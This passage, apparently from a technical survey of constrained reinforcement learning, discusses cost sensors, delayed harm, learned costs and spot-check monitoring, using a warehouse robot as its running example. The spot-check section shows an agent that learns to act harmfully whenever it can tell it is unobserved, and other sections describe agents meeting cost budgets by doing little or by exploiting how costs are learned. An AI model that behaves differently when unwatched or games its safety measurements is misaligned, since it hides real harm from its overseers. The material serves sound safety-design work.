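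The developers test the trained vehicle on 1,000 random layouts, and it passes. A separate verification team, whose plan the developers can't see, then tests it on 500 random layouts and another 250 in which it starts close to the obstacle. It passes on the random layouts. When it starts close to the obstacle, it reaches the goal only 57.6% of the time and averages 23.48 timesteps in unsafe zones, so it fails two requirements and the team has to return to an earlier stage. One of the passes is also doubtful, because the limit of 20 timesteps applies to every mission but the reported evidence is an average of about 15.5, so many missions could have exceeded the limit.

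None of the documents that Imrie and colleagues list is specifically evidence about the cost sensor. The closest requirement is in the data-management stage, where data must be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. Their example of accuracy for ordinary machine learning is having at least three experts check each picture of a skin lesion. This checks the labels, and a cost sensor needs the same kind of check. For reinforcement learning, however, they apply accuracy to the simulator's dynamics. The cost function goes into the development log, but the method doesn't require testing it against real events.

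The omission causes no trouble in the example because the program computes the penalty from the simulator's exact positions. It gives the vehicle's 48 range readings to the policy but doesn't use them to compute the penalty. A real vehicle would not have exact positions, so designers would need a sensor to detect the zones and collisions, and separate evidence that the sensor works.

A test is useful even for a computed cost. The printed reward formula subtracts a collision cost of −10, so a collision would add 10 to the reward. The printed condition for reaching the goal also uses the number that the state definition assigns to a collision. Both are presumably misprints, since the trained vehicle hit the obstacle in only 5% to 8% of trials. If either error were in the code, driving the vehicle into the obstacle once and checking the output would reveal it.

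AMLAS-RL is still a good framework for the table above. A team can treat the cost sensor as a separate component and check it against the four data properties. This check would have shown immediately that the bumper failed on completeness.

### An image model as an early warning

A series of three 2026 papers by Samuel Tetteh and Cody Fleming of Iowa State University shows how easily a plausible sensor can be mistaken for a working one. In most driving simulators, the cost is zero until the car touches something. Tetteh and Fleming wanted a cost that would rise before contact, and they tried to get it from CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures that scores how similar a picture is to a sentence. They used CLIP frozen, meaning without further training.

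Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Seeing Before Colliding*, made the original claim in June. At each step, CLIP compares the rendered frame with four captions about safe driving and four about danger, such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". The outputs enter training in three ways:

1. Similarity to the safe captions adds a small bonus to the reward.
2. Similarity to the danger captions, averaged over the training batch, pushes the multiplier up. This adds η₂(c̄ − τ) to the usual update, where c̄ is the average danger score, τ = 0.5 is a reference level and η₂ = 0.01.
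3. The difference between the two similarities gives a confidence weight between 0 and 1, which scales the CLIP signal.

The main test was FormulaOne, a simulated race car on a walled track divided into seven stages. Each step in contact with a barrier adds 1 to the cost, and the budget is 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. Tetteh and Fleming reported that only the full system achieved a substantial return while keeping to the budget in most training runs. Its return was about 40 according to the abstract, but 31.8 in the results table, at a mean cost of 22.5. The purely reactive constrained methods achieved almost no return. A plot of one episode showed the danger score rising before a collision. On the Medium setting of MetaDrive, a driving simulator with traffic, the rate of catastrophes (episodes with a cost more than four times the budget) fell from 41% to 26%.

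### What the September controls removed

In September, *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* presented the same method and withdrew most of these claims. It appears to use many of the same FormulaOne training runs, since several costs and their spreads match to the decimal, but it uses a different set of controls.

The logged return was the first measure to fail, because it included the CLIP bonus, which added about 0.064 per step almost regardless of what the car did. In one configuration, the bonus made up 63.63 of a logged return of 63.88. When evaluated without the bonus, the full system earned 0.06. Reaching one stage of the track earns 10, and no policy reached a stage in 1,000 evaluation episodes.

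The early-warning term had almost no effect. With an average danger score of 0.624, it added 0.01 × (0.624 − 0.5), or about 0.0012, to a budget gap whose typical size was 15.2. Replaying the logged updates without the term changed the multiplier by at most 0.00036. Neither a larger weight nor a perfect collision detector would have made the term give early warning, because averaging over a batch of 20,000 steps discards the order of events.

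The September paper tested whether the danger score gave a frame-by-frame warning, using frames from 1 to 40 steps before contact. It measured AUC, the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. All 96 AUC values for the CLIP scores fell between 0.149 and 0.497, which means that the scores were usually lower before contact, when a danger score should be higher. Counting the steps since the start of the episode did better, at 0.512 to 0.614. The June paper had supported the idea of a frame-by-frame warning with AUC values of 0.78 and 0.82 for the confidence weight, but those values measured how well the weight picked out frames in which the car was already in contact.

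The MetaDrive result changed as well. The June paper tested on training scenarios, though it described them as held out. The evaluation code divides a scenario's number by the size of the training pool and uses the remainder, so scenario 10,007 is training scenario 7. Traffic also changed at random between episodes, and reusing one simulator let each episode affect the next. The September evaluation fixed the traffic, started a fresh simulator for each episode and ran more episodes, but it still used training scenarios.

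| MetaDrive setting | Earlier evaluation: baseline → with CLIP | September evaluation: baseline → with CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30.0% → 35.0% | 14.0% → 32.7% |
| Medium | 41.0% → 26.0% | 26.0% → 28.0% |
| Hard | 28.3% → 26.7% | 31.6% → 19.4% |

The benefit appeared on Medium in the first evaluation and on Hard in the second. The two evaluations also used different trained policies, so the table doesn't show which change was responsible. The reduction on Hard has a 95% interval of 3.2 to 21.8 percentage points, which excludes zero. But the CLIP system's catastrophe rate on Hard differed by 8.2 points between two sets of training runs with the same settings.

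### Low cost from doing very little

An agent that barely moves will rarely hit anything. For example, a parked race car would meet the FormulaOne budget unless it started against a barrier. The harm really is low in such cases, so the sensor isn't at fault, but a useless sensor can look effective.

Across the averages of six FormulaOne methods, cost correlated at +0.978 with the distance the car travelled. That figure overstates the case. Two methods that drove much further and crashed much more produce most of it, and across 950 individual episodes the correlation was only 0.382. Dividing the reported costs by distance and by progress towards the next goal gives a clearer picture:

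| Method | Cost per episode | Distance | Progress | Cost per unit of distance | Cost per unit of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (no constraint) | 342.0 | 5.69 | 2.29 | 60 | 149 |
| Lagrangian PPO, other settings | 85.8 | 3.47 | 1.05 | 25 | 82 |
| CPO | 38.9 | 2.23 | 0.53 | 17 | 73 |
| CLIP bonus only | 21.6 | 1.91 | 0.57 | 11 | 38 |
| CLIP bonus and multiplier term | 22.6 | 2.14 | 0.55 | 11 | 41 |
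| The same with the confidence weight | 15.7 | 2.31 | 0.40 | 7 | 40 |

The version with the confidence weight has the lowest cost per episode and per unit of distance. Per unit of progress, it does no better than the other two CLIP versions, because it drove slightly further than they did but made less progress. These ratios are rough, since each method has only two to five trained policies, but they show why the choice of denominator matters. For a delivery robot, the natural denominator is the number of completed deliveries.

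Inactivity also accounts for part of the MetaDrive Hard result. With CLIP, 28.6% of episodes had no cost and a low return, compared with 5.2% for the baseline. Without those episodes, the catastrophe rate is 27.2% with CLIP and 33.3% for the baseline, so the difference shrinks from 12.2 points to about 6.

The choice of baseline matters just as much. On FormulaOne, the full system had a catastrophe rate of 8.0%. That is lower than the 18.3% of a Lagrangian baseline trained with different settings, but higher than the 2.5% of the two-run baseline from the previous section, which was trained with the same settings as the full system.

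### What the score was measuring

The September paper showed that the danger score didn't rise before contact. In October, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) asked in *IT IS NOT SEEING THE HAZARD* what CLIP's output does respond to. They applied CLIP to recordings of policies that had never received its output, so the score could not have influenced the driving. Within each episode, they then compared frames from shortly before a contact to contact-free frames.

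Over 130 contacts, the confidence weight began to fall about 20 steps (0.8 seconds) before contact. So the picture did contain some advance information, even though the danger score didn't rise. The fall could mean that CLIP noticed the barrier, or that the frame had stopped looking like a car on a racetrack, as it might once the car had drifted out of line. Several tests favour the second explanation:

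- Comparing only frames with a similar distance and direction to the nearest barrier left the fall almost unchanged, at 0.131 to 0.153 instead of 0.160.
- The fall was 1.37 standard deviations when the nearest barrier was far away and 0.34 when it was near, where it could have been chance. A barrier detector should show the opposite, although the researchers did not formally test the difference.
- Replacing the safe captions with their negations ("the racecar is not centered on the track…") barely changed how their similarity fell before contact, from 0.527 to 0.507.
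- Captions about unrelated scenes, such as a bowl of fruit, reversed the direction.
- A score with no contrast between safe and dangerous captions, only their average, kept 73% of the effect.

All eight captions describe a car being driven, most of them on a track, and the score mainly reflects how well the frame fits that scene. This is why the title claims that the score measures its caption bank.

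The finding applies to one version of CLIP. With a larger version and the same captions, the danger score did rise before contact, but nobody has yet tested whether that rise reflects the hazard. The camera view also mattered, though not consistently across tasks. The signal appeared only in the driver's view on FormulaOne and only in the overhead views in another task, and Tetteh and Fleming found no signal in MetaDrive's top-down view.

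They also retrained the agents on MetaDrive Hard with the confidence weight fixed at 0.85. The catastrophe rate was 17.6%, compared with 19.2% for the real weight and 28.1% without CLIP. A third CLIP group received weights recorded in a different episode and had a rate of 21.0%. The differences among the three CLIP groups could be due to chance, so the improvement doesn't depend on the weight matching the current frame. Tetteh and Fleming conclude that the gain can arise without any frame-dependent visual information. If these runs used the September formula, their conclusion is too strong, because the bonus that the weight multiplies still depends on the frame.

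### Tests to run before training

The experiments in the three papers used thousands of hours of computing to establish something that tests with recordings and a few changed captions could have shown at the start. The same tests work for most cost sensors, such as a camera and classifier that the warehouse designer might use to watch behind the robot and score the danger of a rear collision.

**The test changes only the hazard.** The designer records the robot reversing down an aisle, then repeats the run with a dummy standing in the way. The floor, lighting and speed stay the same, so any difference in the score comes from the dummy. In simulation, the two runs can match exactly apart from the hazard. Tetteh and Fleming made flat floor hazards 30 times taller without changing the agent's path, because the agent passes through them.

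One test changes the scene and keeps the hazard the same. The dummy stands at the same distance in different aisles, under different lights, with the robot carrying different boxes. The score should stay about the same. If it varies more across these scenes than when the dummy appears and disappears, the sensor is mostly measuring the scene. For a sensor that works from written descriptions, the designer should also negate the descriptions and check that the score reverses.

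The sensor should be compared with trivial baselines, such as a constant, the time since the episode began, and a simple image statistic. On FormulaOne, CLIP's advantage over a simple measure of edges in the image could have been due to chance. If a short training run is feasible, one group of agents should receive sensor readings from a different episode. The comparison should also include a parked robot, to show how much of the budget an agent can meet by doing nothing.

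**The designer should measure detection on behaviour unlike the calibration data.** As the previous section showed, the detection rate averaged over normal driving can be much higher than the rate for the trained policy. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that good calibration on average doesn't establish that predictions are well calibrated on the plans an optimiser selects. The designer should script odd behaviour, including reversing, turning on the spot and nudging things slowly, and report the detection rate for each type separately.

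With invented results, 30 staged contacts of each type might fill in the bumper's missing detection rates like this:

| Action | Contacts recorded | Detection rate | Lowest plausible rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards, fast | 29 of 30 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Forwards, slow | 21 of 30 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Turning | 4 of 30 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Reversing | 0 of 30 | 0 | 0 |

Slow contacts often fail to close the switch. The rate for turning is slightly above the zero the designer had entered, because the corner of the bumper sometimes catches a shelf. The budget rule from the previous section should use the lowest rate in the last column. That rate is currently zero, so no budget is tight enough. If the designer forbids reversing and fits side bumpers that detect contacts at least as well as the front one does at low speed, the lowest rate becomes 0.53. A limit of 0.5 true contacts per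 episode then requires a budget of about 0.27 recorded contacts.

Staged contacts cover only the behaviour the designer thought of. A trained agent may touch a shelf in a different way, so the detection rates need to be checked again on the trained policy.

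## Assigning costs to harm that is reported late

In the harm-and-sensor table for the warehouse robot, the returns desk records broken goods, but only days after the robot handled the box. The policy update needs a cost for each action, so the designer has to decide which action to assign each late report to and how much weight to give it.

A cost can arrive late for several reasons. A box may break at once, but the customer may take days to report it. A knock may weaken a shelf that collapses an hour later, so the harm itself is late. Or an inspector may call a whole shift unacceptable without saying what went wrong or when.

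Delays in reporting harm differ from those control engineers usually study. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (Alves Neto, 2026) surveys outdated observations, commands that take effect late and slow messages between agents. A common remedy is to add recent observations and actions to the policy's input. This helps a robot steer by an old camera image, but it doesn't let the training algorithm determine which action broke a box.

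### Late reports of immediate harm

If the harm happened when the robot handled the box, the remedy is mostly record-keeping. The system stores each box's number with the step at which the robot handled it. When a return arrives, the system adds the full cost to that step. If it logged the cost on arrival instead, it would assign the cost to whatever the robot was doing that day.

The designer also has to decide when a batch of episodes is complete. Suppose the robot breaks 1 box per episode, the budget is 0.5, and customers report 30% of breakages within two days and 95% within two weeks. After two days the recorded cost is 0.3, which is under budget, so the multiplier falls even though the true average is twice the budget. Dividing the early count by 0.3 corrects the average if customers report every kind of breakage equally fast. If they notice shattered plates immediately and cracked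 ones weeks later, a policy that cracks plates will still look safer than it is.

Most Lagrangian methods train on episodes from the current policy, so waiting for the reports means either pausing training for two weeks between updates or using costs from an older policy.

### How discounting shrinks late harm

When training evaluates an action, it weights a cost that arrives k steps later by γᵏ, where γ is the discount factor. A γ of 0.99 is common. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026), for example, lists it among its settings for tasks of up to 1,000 steps.

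| Delay between action and harm | Weight at γ = 0.99 | Weight at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 100 steps | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 500 steps | 0.0066 | 0.61 |
| 1,500 steps, in an episode of 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

At γ = 0.99, a cost 500 steps away counts for about 0.7% of its size. A shelf collapse with a cost of 50 would then weigh 0.33, less than one immediate bump with a cost of 1.

The weight γᵏ therefore acts like a detection rate. When delays differ between actions, training favours the actions whose harm comes later.

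Some systems compare the undiscounted total cost with the budget but discount costs in the policy update. If discounting reduces a cost 500 steps away to 0.66% of its original value, the multiplier keeps rising until that 0.66% outweighs the reward. The policy update then penalises immediate harm about 150 times as heavily as the same amount of harm 500 steps away.

Harm that appears after an episode ends has a recorded cost of zero, so no multiplier can penalize it. Many implementations add the cost critic's forecast of later costs when they cut an episode off. But the critic learns only from recorded costs, so nothing trains it to predict a harm that has never occurred during an episode.

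Safety stops can keep harm out of the recorded data in the same way. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes people stopping a robot whenever it approaches an obstacle during data collection. The last recorded state looks safe, even though the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle without the stop.

### Longer episodes, a separate discount and a running total

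If an episode ends before the harm appears, the simplest remedy is to lengthen it. After the last delivery, the simulation can keep running without further reward until any weakened shelf would have fallen. This requires the designer to know roughly how long the harm takes and the simulator to model the slow damage. Longer episodes also reduce the number that can be run in the same computing time, and they don't change the discount on late costs.

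Using a separate discount for cost, such as 0.999, gives distant harm more weight while the reward keeps its usual 0.99. This discount needs its own cost critic and a new budget. One contact every hundred steps adds up to a discounted total of 1 at 0.99 and 10 at 0.999, so an unchanged budget would become ten times as strict. The earlier bound on missed cost, e/(1 − γ), also grows tenfold. The weight of cost relative to reward now rises during the episode and by step 500 is about 92 times what it was at the start, so the best policy may act differently early and late in the same state.

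Another option is to include the running total of cost in the state, so that the policy can take the remaining budget into account. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, call this total the stock. It starts at minus the budget and passes zero when the agent exceeds the budget. In the version that follows from the theory, the agent divides the stock by γ at every step, so a cost of 1 grows to about 152 after 500 steps. The version they adopted adds up the costs without dividing by γ. Dividing by γ did substantially worse than every other variant they tried. They suggest that the inflated totals are hard to learn from and don't match a benchmark that limits the plain sum, but they have no theoretical explanation.

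Giving an agent the total cost did not by itself keep it within budget. In one task, a simulated car drives to goals among hazards with a cost budget of 25. With a constraint on average cost, an agent exceeded the budget in 29.2% of episodes without the total and 32.6% with it. When Moghimi and Ávila Pires changed the constraint to penalise only cost above the budget, the agent with the total exceeded it in 0.7% of episodes, and its return fell from 36.8 to 30.1.

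A running total suits harm caused by accumulated damage, such as a shelf that fails after its tenth knock. It includes only recorded costs, so it can't track damage that builds up unobserved. The critic still discounts future costs.

### Early indicators

An early indicator is a quantity that can be recorded immediately during training and predicts harm reported later. For broken goods, it could be the reading from a jolt sensor in the robot's tray. The designer should first compare the indicator with the late reports. If the returns desk reports 60 broken boxes and the sensor registered a jolt for 54 of them, it caught 90%. As with any cost sensor, the designer needs to measure this rate separately for each way of handling a box, and again for the newly trained policy, which may have learned to squeeze boxes until they break without a jolt.

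Xue and colleagues build an indicator for datasets that contain few or no accidents. Their system, PROCO, gives a language model a written description of the task and its safety rule, and the model writes a cost function that marks unsafe states and states close to them. PROCO checks that the function flags all of up to 100 recorded unsafe transitions, if any exist, and an acceptable share of the safe data. If either check fails, the language model rewrites the function using feedback. PROCO then uses a learned simulator to look for recorded states that lead to a violation within a few steps.

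Xue and colleagues report large safety gains from this procedure, but the test of the cost function is weaker than it looks. Flagging 100 out of 100 examples would normally support a detection rate of at least 97%, with 95% confidence, but the language model may have revised the function after it failed on those same examples. The examples are also states that were already unsafe, so they don't test whether the indicator predicts later harm, and that prediction depends on the simulator.

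### Spreading a cost over earlier steps

Learned credit assignment moves a late cost back to the actions that seem to have led to it. If it finds the right action, discounting no longer matters, because the cost is assigned to the same step as the action. In *From Text to Trajectory*, Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2024) apply this method to written rules such as "Don't touch lava after you touch grass", where the agent ordinarily receives a cost only when it touches the lava. Their system trains on recorded episodes that each end when a rule is broken, paired with the text of that rule. It learns costs for the earlier steps that add up to a predicted cost for the episode. Dong and colleagues report violation rates up to four times lower than for agents trained on the true cost.

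The TraCeS method of Low and colleagues doesn't need the step at which the rule was broken, the cost function or the limit. It needs only labels that mark episodes as acceptable or unacceptable, and it assumes that an unacceptable episode can't become acceptable again. Training works like this:

1. Run the policy and select some episodes for labelling. A label can cover a whole episode or everything up to a given step.
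2. Train a recurrent network, which reads an episode one step at a time, to predict the labels. It gives each step a factor between 0 and 1. The product of the factors so far is the predicted probability that the episode is still acceptable.
3. Convert each factor into a cost by taking minus its natural logarithm. A factor of 1 costs nothing, and a factor of 0.5 costs 0.69.
4. Choose the share d of episodes that must be acceptable, normally 0.9, and limit the expected sum of these costs to −log d, which is 0.105.
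5. Train the policy with a standard Lagrangian method. The policy and the cost critic also receive the network's summary of the episode so far. Then return to step 1.

For instance, an episode with factors 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.9 has a predicted 45% chance of being acceptable and a total cost of 0.80.

If the predictions are right, a policy within this budget also reaches the target share, because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. However, the budget is stricter than necessary. Suppose 95% of episodes are certain to be acceptable and the other 5% each have a 10% chance of being acceptable. The acceptable share is 95.5%, above the 90% target, but the expected cost is 0.115, which exceeds the budget.

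Discounting removes this protection, and Low and colleagues discount the learned costs in tasks without a fixed end. A factor of 0.01 at step 500 has a cost of 4.6, but at γ = 0.99 it adds only 0.03 to the discounted sum. The episode therefore fits the budget, although it has a 1% chance of being acceptable.

### How well TraCeS worked

Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated control tasks, in which an episode became unacceptable once its true cost passed 25. The simulator produced the labels from the exact cost, so no harm went unrecorded. The main runs had a label every 20 steps, or every 5 in the shorter tasks, so an episode of 1,000 steps had 50 labels. The network trained on a labelled dataset before the policy began to learn.

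Under these conditions, the mean cost was below 25 on all 12 tasks. A simpler method that estimates a cost and a threshold separately exceeded 25 on seven tasks. Lagrangian PPO, which received the true cost, exceeded 25 on five.

With a single label at the end of each episode, the results were less reliable:

| Task | Mean cost, true cost supplied | Mean cost, TraCeS with a label every 5 or 20 steps | Mean cost, TraCeS with one label per episode |
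|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four-legged runner) | 14.4 | 19.5 | 16.6 |
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | 2.1 | 22.4 | 50.8 |
| AntRun (runner between boundaries) | 25.4 | 21.4 | 26.6 |
| CarRun (car between boundaries) | 22.0 | 23.3 | 6.2 |

Costs on HalfCheetah varied widely around the average, with a standard deviation of 51.6. Wrong labels also raised costs on some tasks. With 1,000 labelled episodes, reversing 5% of the labels raised the mean cost for Hopper, a one-legged robot, from 18.0 to 33.9. The claim that costs stay near or below the limit on every task with up to 10% wrong labels is therefore somewhat overstated.

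In a small test with a human labeller and 100 labelled episodes per run, HalfCheetah had to stay upright for 150 steps. It did so in 66.7% of test episodes, compared with 33.3% with the simpler method. There were only three runs, and their results varied widely.

The learned costs tend to peak where the true total crosses the limit of 25. This helps a policy stay under the limit, but it doesn't measure harm. If an episode contains 26 equal collisions, the 26th may be assigned most of the cost because it took the episode over the limit. A policy can also learn that the first 25 carry no penalty. Mean costs of 24.1 and 24.7 on two tasks are consistent with this but don't prove it. Low and colleagues describe the credits as "control-relevant safety surrogates rather than identifiable recovery of hidden ground-truth costs".

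### RLSF and what it assumes

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) presents an earlier method called RLSF. An evaluator watches an episode split into segments of a chosen length and marks a segment unsafe if any step in it is unsafe. RLSF copies each segment's label to every step in it. It then gives a step a cost of 1 if its state-action pair appears more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones, and 0 otherwise.

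| | RLSF | TraCeS |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on total cost | The designer supplies it | The labels imply it; the designer supplies the acceptable share d |
| True cost of a step | 0 or 1, set by the current state and action | Unknown, and may depend on earlier steps |
| Meaning of a bad label | At least one step in the segment was unsafe | The episode had become unacceptable by that point |
| Error when the labels are correct | Overestimates the cost | Can go either way |

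The learned cost overestimates the true cost because harmless steps share segments with harmful ones. The overestimate is guaranteed to disappear only when each segment is a single step. Chirra and colleagues prove that, with correct labels and enough data, a policy that is safe under the learned cost is also safe under the true cost.

The proof fails if the evaluator misses harm. Suppose an action always does harm, but the evaluator notices the harm in only 40% of the episodes that contain the action. The action then appears more often in episodes labeled safe than in those labeled unsafe, so RLSF gives it a cost of zero. TraCeS would ideally learn a 60% chance of acceptance and assign a cost of 0.51, which would still restrain the action, but too weakly.

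In tests with simulated feedback, RLSF achieved at least about 80% of the return of the best run given the true cost on 7 of 11 benchmark tasks. Whole-episode labels were enough for the tasks that limited speed or position. The four tasks with obstacles needed a label for every step because contact with an obstacle was brief. The driving tasks also needed a label for every step, because an untrained policy was so unsafe that longer segments would all have received the same label.

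### Two actions that always occur together

Suppose the warehouse robot can take either a ramp or the flat route, and can unload either quickly or slowly. In 50 of 100 labelled episodes, it took the ramp and unloaded quickly, and a box broke in 40 of them. In the other 50, it took the flat route and unloaded slowly, and no box broke.

To fit these invented results, TraCeS has to learn factors whose product is 0.2, which means costs that add up to 1.61. The labels don't determine how to divide this cost between the actions:

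| Explanation | Cost of the ramp | Cost of fast unloading | Predicted breakage, ramp alone | Predicted breakage, fast unloading alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ramp breaks boxes | 1.61 | 0 | 80% | 0% |
| Fast unloading breaks boxes | 0 | 1.61 | 0% | 80% |
| Each does so independently | 0.80 | 0.80 | 55% | 55% |
| Only the combination does | 0 | 1.61 after the ramp, otherwise 0 | 0% | 0% |

All four explanations predict 80% breakage when both actions are taken and none when neither is. They fit the labels equally well, so more episodes of the same two kinds would not distinguish them. The network's starting weights and design determine which one it learns.

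If fast unloading causes the breakages but the network assigns the cost to the ramp, training will eliminate use of the ramp and keep the fast unloading. The learned cost will fall to zero while 80% of episodes still break a box. RLSF instead gives both actions a cost of 1, because each appears in 10 good episodes and 40 bad ones. Under a budget of zero, the robot stops doing both, which ends the breakages but loses the time that the ramp would have saved.

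Once the policy unloads quickly without the ramp, labels on the new episodes could reveal the mistake, but neither method guarantees that anyone will label them. RLSF selects episodes that contain unfamiliar states, so an episode that combines familiar states in a new way may never reach the evaluator. TraCeS selects episodes whose predicted cost is most uncertain, so it can skip an episode whose cost is predicted confidently but wrongly.

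The designer can settle the question by making the robot perform each action alone. If fast unloading alone breaks a box in even 55% of episodes, the chance of seeing no breakage in ten trials is about 0.03%. Inspecting the boxes between the ramp and the unloading point would also help, though each inspection costs money. Low and colleagues likewise suggest that frequent labels help separate the cause of a violation from behaviour that accompanies it. When they lengthened the interval between labels from 20 steps to 100, the mean cost rose from 22.6 to 28.0 on a walking task but fell slightly on Ant. Until the designer has tested each action alone, the cautious choice is to assign the full cost to both.

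## Deciding how often to measure

Inspecting every box after each of the robot's moves would show which action broke a box, but it requires paying an inspector and leaving the robot idle during inspections. Measuring a small random share of the steps is often enough to limit an average cost, provided the agent can't tell which steps are measured.

### Spot checks

A spot check is a thorough measurement on a randomly chosen step or episode. At each step, the computer orders a check with probability p. If the check finds a cost of c, the computer records c/p. On unchecked steps, it records zero. With p = 0.05, the computer multiplies each cost it finds by 20 to make up for similar costs on unchecked steps.

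The average is correct because a step with cost c adds c/p with probability p and nothing otherwise, for an expected value of p × c/p = c. This holds for every action, so spot checks work like the uniform sensor described earlier, which misses most harm but misses the same share for every action. This works only if the check itself finds the harm.

The disadvantage is noise. Suppose harm is a yes-or-no event that occurs on a share h of steps. The recorded value is then 1/p with probability ph and zero otherwise. Its mean square is ph × 1/p² = h/p, so its variance is h/p − h². For h = 0.02 and 10,000 independent steps:

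| | Every step measured | 5% of steps checked |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements | 10,000 | about 500 |
| Harmful steps found, on average | 200 | 10 |
| Variance per step | 0.0196 | 0.3996 |
| Standard error of the average | 0.0014 | 0.0063 |
| Typical range of estimates (95%) | 0.017 to 0.023 | 0.008 to 0.032 |

Spot checks would need about 204,000 steps, with about 10,200 checks, to match the precision of full measurement. Precision therefore depends almost entirely on the number of checks rather than the share of steps they cover. Real harm tends to cluster, which makes both standard errors larger than those in the table.

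Spot checks are poor at finding rare disasters. If a harm occurs once in 10,000 steps, 500 checks have only a 5% chance of finding it. If the checks find nothing, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence.

A cheap sensor can reduce the noise. The computer records the sensor's reading on every step. On checked steps, it also subtracts the reading from the checked cost, divides the result by p, and adds that to the reading. If the sensor catches 90% of the harm and gives no false alarms, the standard error in the example falls from 0.0063 to 0.0024 with the same number of checks. If training then moves the policy toward harm the sensor misses, the estimate becomes noisier but its average stays correct. The average correction also estimates the cost per step that the sensor misses.

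Noise also affects the training loop. A multiplier near zero can rise after an unlucky batch but can't fall below zero after a lucky one, so noisy costs push it up on average. Larger batches or a smaller step size reduce this effect.

### Checks the agent can predict

The average is correct only if the agent can't predict or influence which steps the checks cover. In the earlier robot example, driving fast earned 10 and did 1 unit of harm per step, driving slowly earned 3 and did none, and the budget was 0.2. Leave out reversing, and suppose an overhead camera checks 5% of steps. A light on the camera comes on just before each check. The table compares the best policies when the robot can and can't see the light:

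| | Light hidden from the robot | Light visible to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Fast driving on checked steps | 20% | 20% |
| Fast driving on unchecked steps | 20% | 100% |
| Recorded cost | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Reward | 4.4 | 9.72 |
| True harm | 0.2 | 0.96 |

The recorded cost is on budget in both cases, but when the robot can see the light, the true harm is nearly five times the budget. The robot doesn't need to understand inspections to learn to drive fast when the light is off. Costs appear in its training data only when the light is on, so the cost critic learns to predict zero cost for fast driving when it is off.

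It is safest to wait until the agent has acted before choosing which steps to check. For example, cameras can record everything and people can review a random 5% of the footage later. If an inspector has to be present, the agent may notice them and behave differently for the rest of the episode, so the designer should hide the visit or treat that episode's costs as unrepresentative.

An agent's actions may also change the chance of a check, for instance when it moves to an aisle with more cameras. If the computer has the actual probability for each step, it can divide by that instead of the average p, and the estimate stays unbiased. This fails where the probability is zero, or where the agent can interfere with the measurement by lowering the probability below the value the computer uses.

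### How many checks learning needs

Theorists have studied how many checks to make as a trade-off between fees and mistakes. Krueger, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, consider a learner that repeatedly chooses among several actions and sees the reward only if it pays a fixed fee. They measure its regret, which is the reward it loses by not always choosing the best action, plus the fees.

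*Contextual Pandora's Box* (2022) gives a simple rule for a related problem, in which a learner predicts the values of boxes and pays c to open one. The learner divides T rounds into blocks of k and pays in one random round of each block. If its regret with free information would be r(T), its regret under this rule is at most k × r(T/k) + cT/k. The first term accounts for learning from fewer observations, and the second is the total fees.

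If r(T) is √T and each fee is 1, the total is smallest when k is about 1.6 times the cube root of T. The learner then checks about 6% of 1,000 rounds but only 0.6% of 1,000,000. Total regret grows as T^(2/3). *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning* (2024) studies a family of problems for which this is the best possible rate, with paid observation as one of its case studies.

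A designer should be careful about applying this declining rate to a cost constraint. In the original setting, the learner can check less over time because it only has to find out what each choice is worth. Enforcing a constraint also requires responding to policy changes, so checks need to continue throughout training, and the finished policy needs a separate audit. Under the block rule, an agent that notices a check early in a block can infer that the rest of the block has none. Deciding independently at each step whether to check avoids this.

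### Monitored Markov decision processes

In the schemes above, someone other than the agent decides when to measure. But in many systems, the agent's own behaviour determines whether a measurement happens, as when a robot drives into an aisle with a camera. A monitored Markov decision process (Mon-MDP) models this situation as an environment and a monitor that the agent interacts with at the same time (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024, *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*). The environment has the usual states, actions and rewards. The monitor, which could be a camera that the agent can switch on, has its own states and actions and may penalise the agent for using it.

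At every step the environment produces a reward. The monitor then either shows the agent the true reward or returns the symbol ⊥, meaning "not observed". The agent's goal is to maximize the total of all rewards, including those it never sees, minus the monitor's charges. The task therefore stays the same if a supervisor who gives the rewards goes home.

Parisi and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a corridor that has a small coin at the left end and a large one at the right. The agent starts next to the small coin. It can see what a coin is worth only if it first pushes a button, and each push carries a penalty. The best policy is to fetch the large coin without pushing the button, but the agent has to push it at least once to learn this.

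Many exploration methods rely on optimism, which means assigning a high value to anything untried and lowering it after a disappointing result. In the corridor, this goes wrong:

1. Both coins start with the same high estimate.
2. The agent knows that the button is costly and expects no benefit from it, so it doesn't push it.
3. It takes the small coin, which is nearer. The monitor returns ⊥, so the estimate doesn't change.
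4. In the next episode it does the same again.

Parisi and colleagues propose occasionally sending the agent to whichever combination of state and action it has tried least, whatever reward it expects there, and doing so less often as training goes on. They prove that the agent eventually learns an optimal policy, provided it can reach every combination, the monitor never shows a false reward, and every reward is visible under some circumstances.

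### Assuming the worst about what no one can see

The last of those conditions often fails. For example, a warehouse may have aisles with no camera. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) drops that condition. Its algorithm, Monitored MBIE-EB, learns a model of the environment and the monitor and alternates between two kinds of episode. In an "optimize" episode, it assigns the lowest possible reward to any action whose reward it has never observed. In an "observe" episode, it tries to observe those rewards.

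The observe episodes are necessary because caution alone would stop the agent from ever trying to observe a reward that is hard but possible to see. The incentive to keep looking shrinks with each failed attempt, because it depends on the highest plausible chance that another attempt will reveal the reward. At 95% confidence, that upper bound is 26% after 10 failed attempts, 3% after 100 and 0.3% after 1,000.

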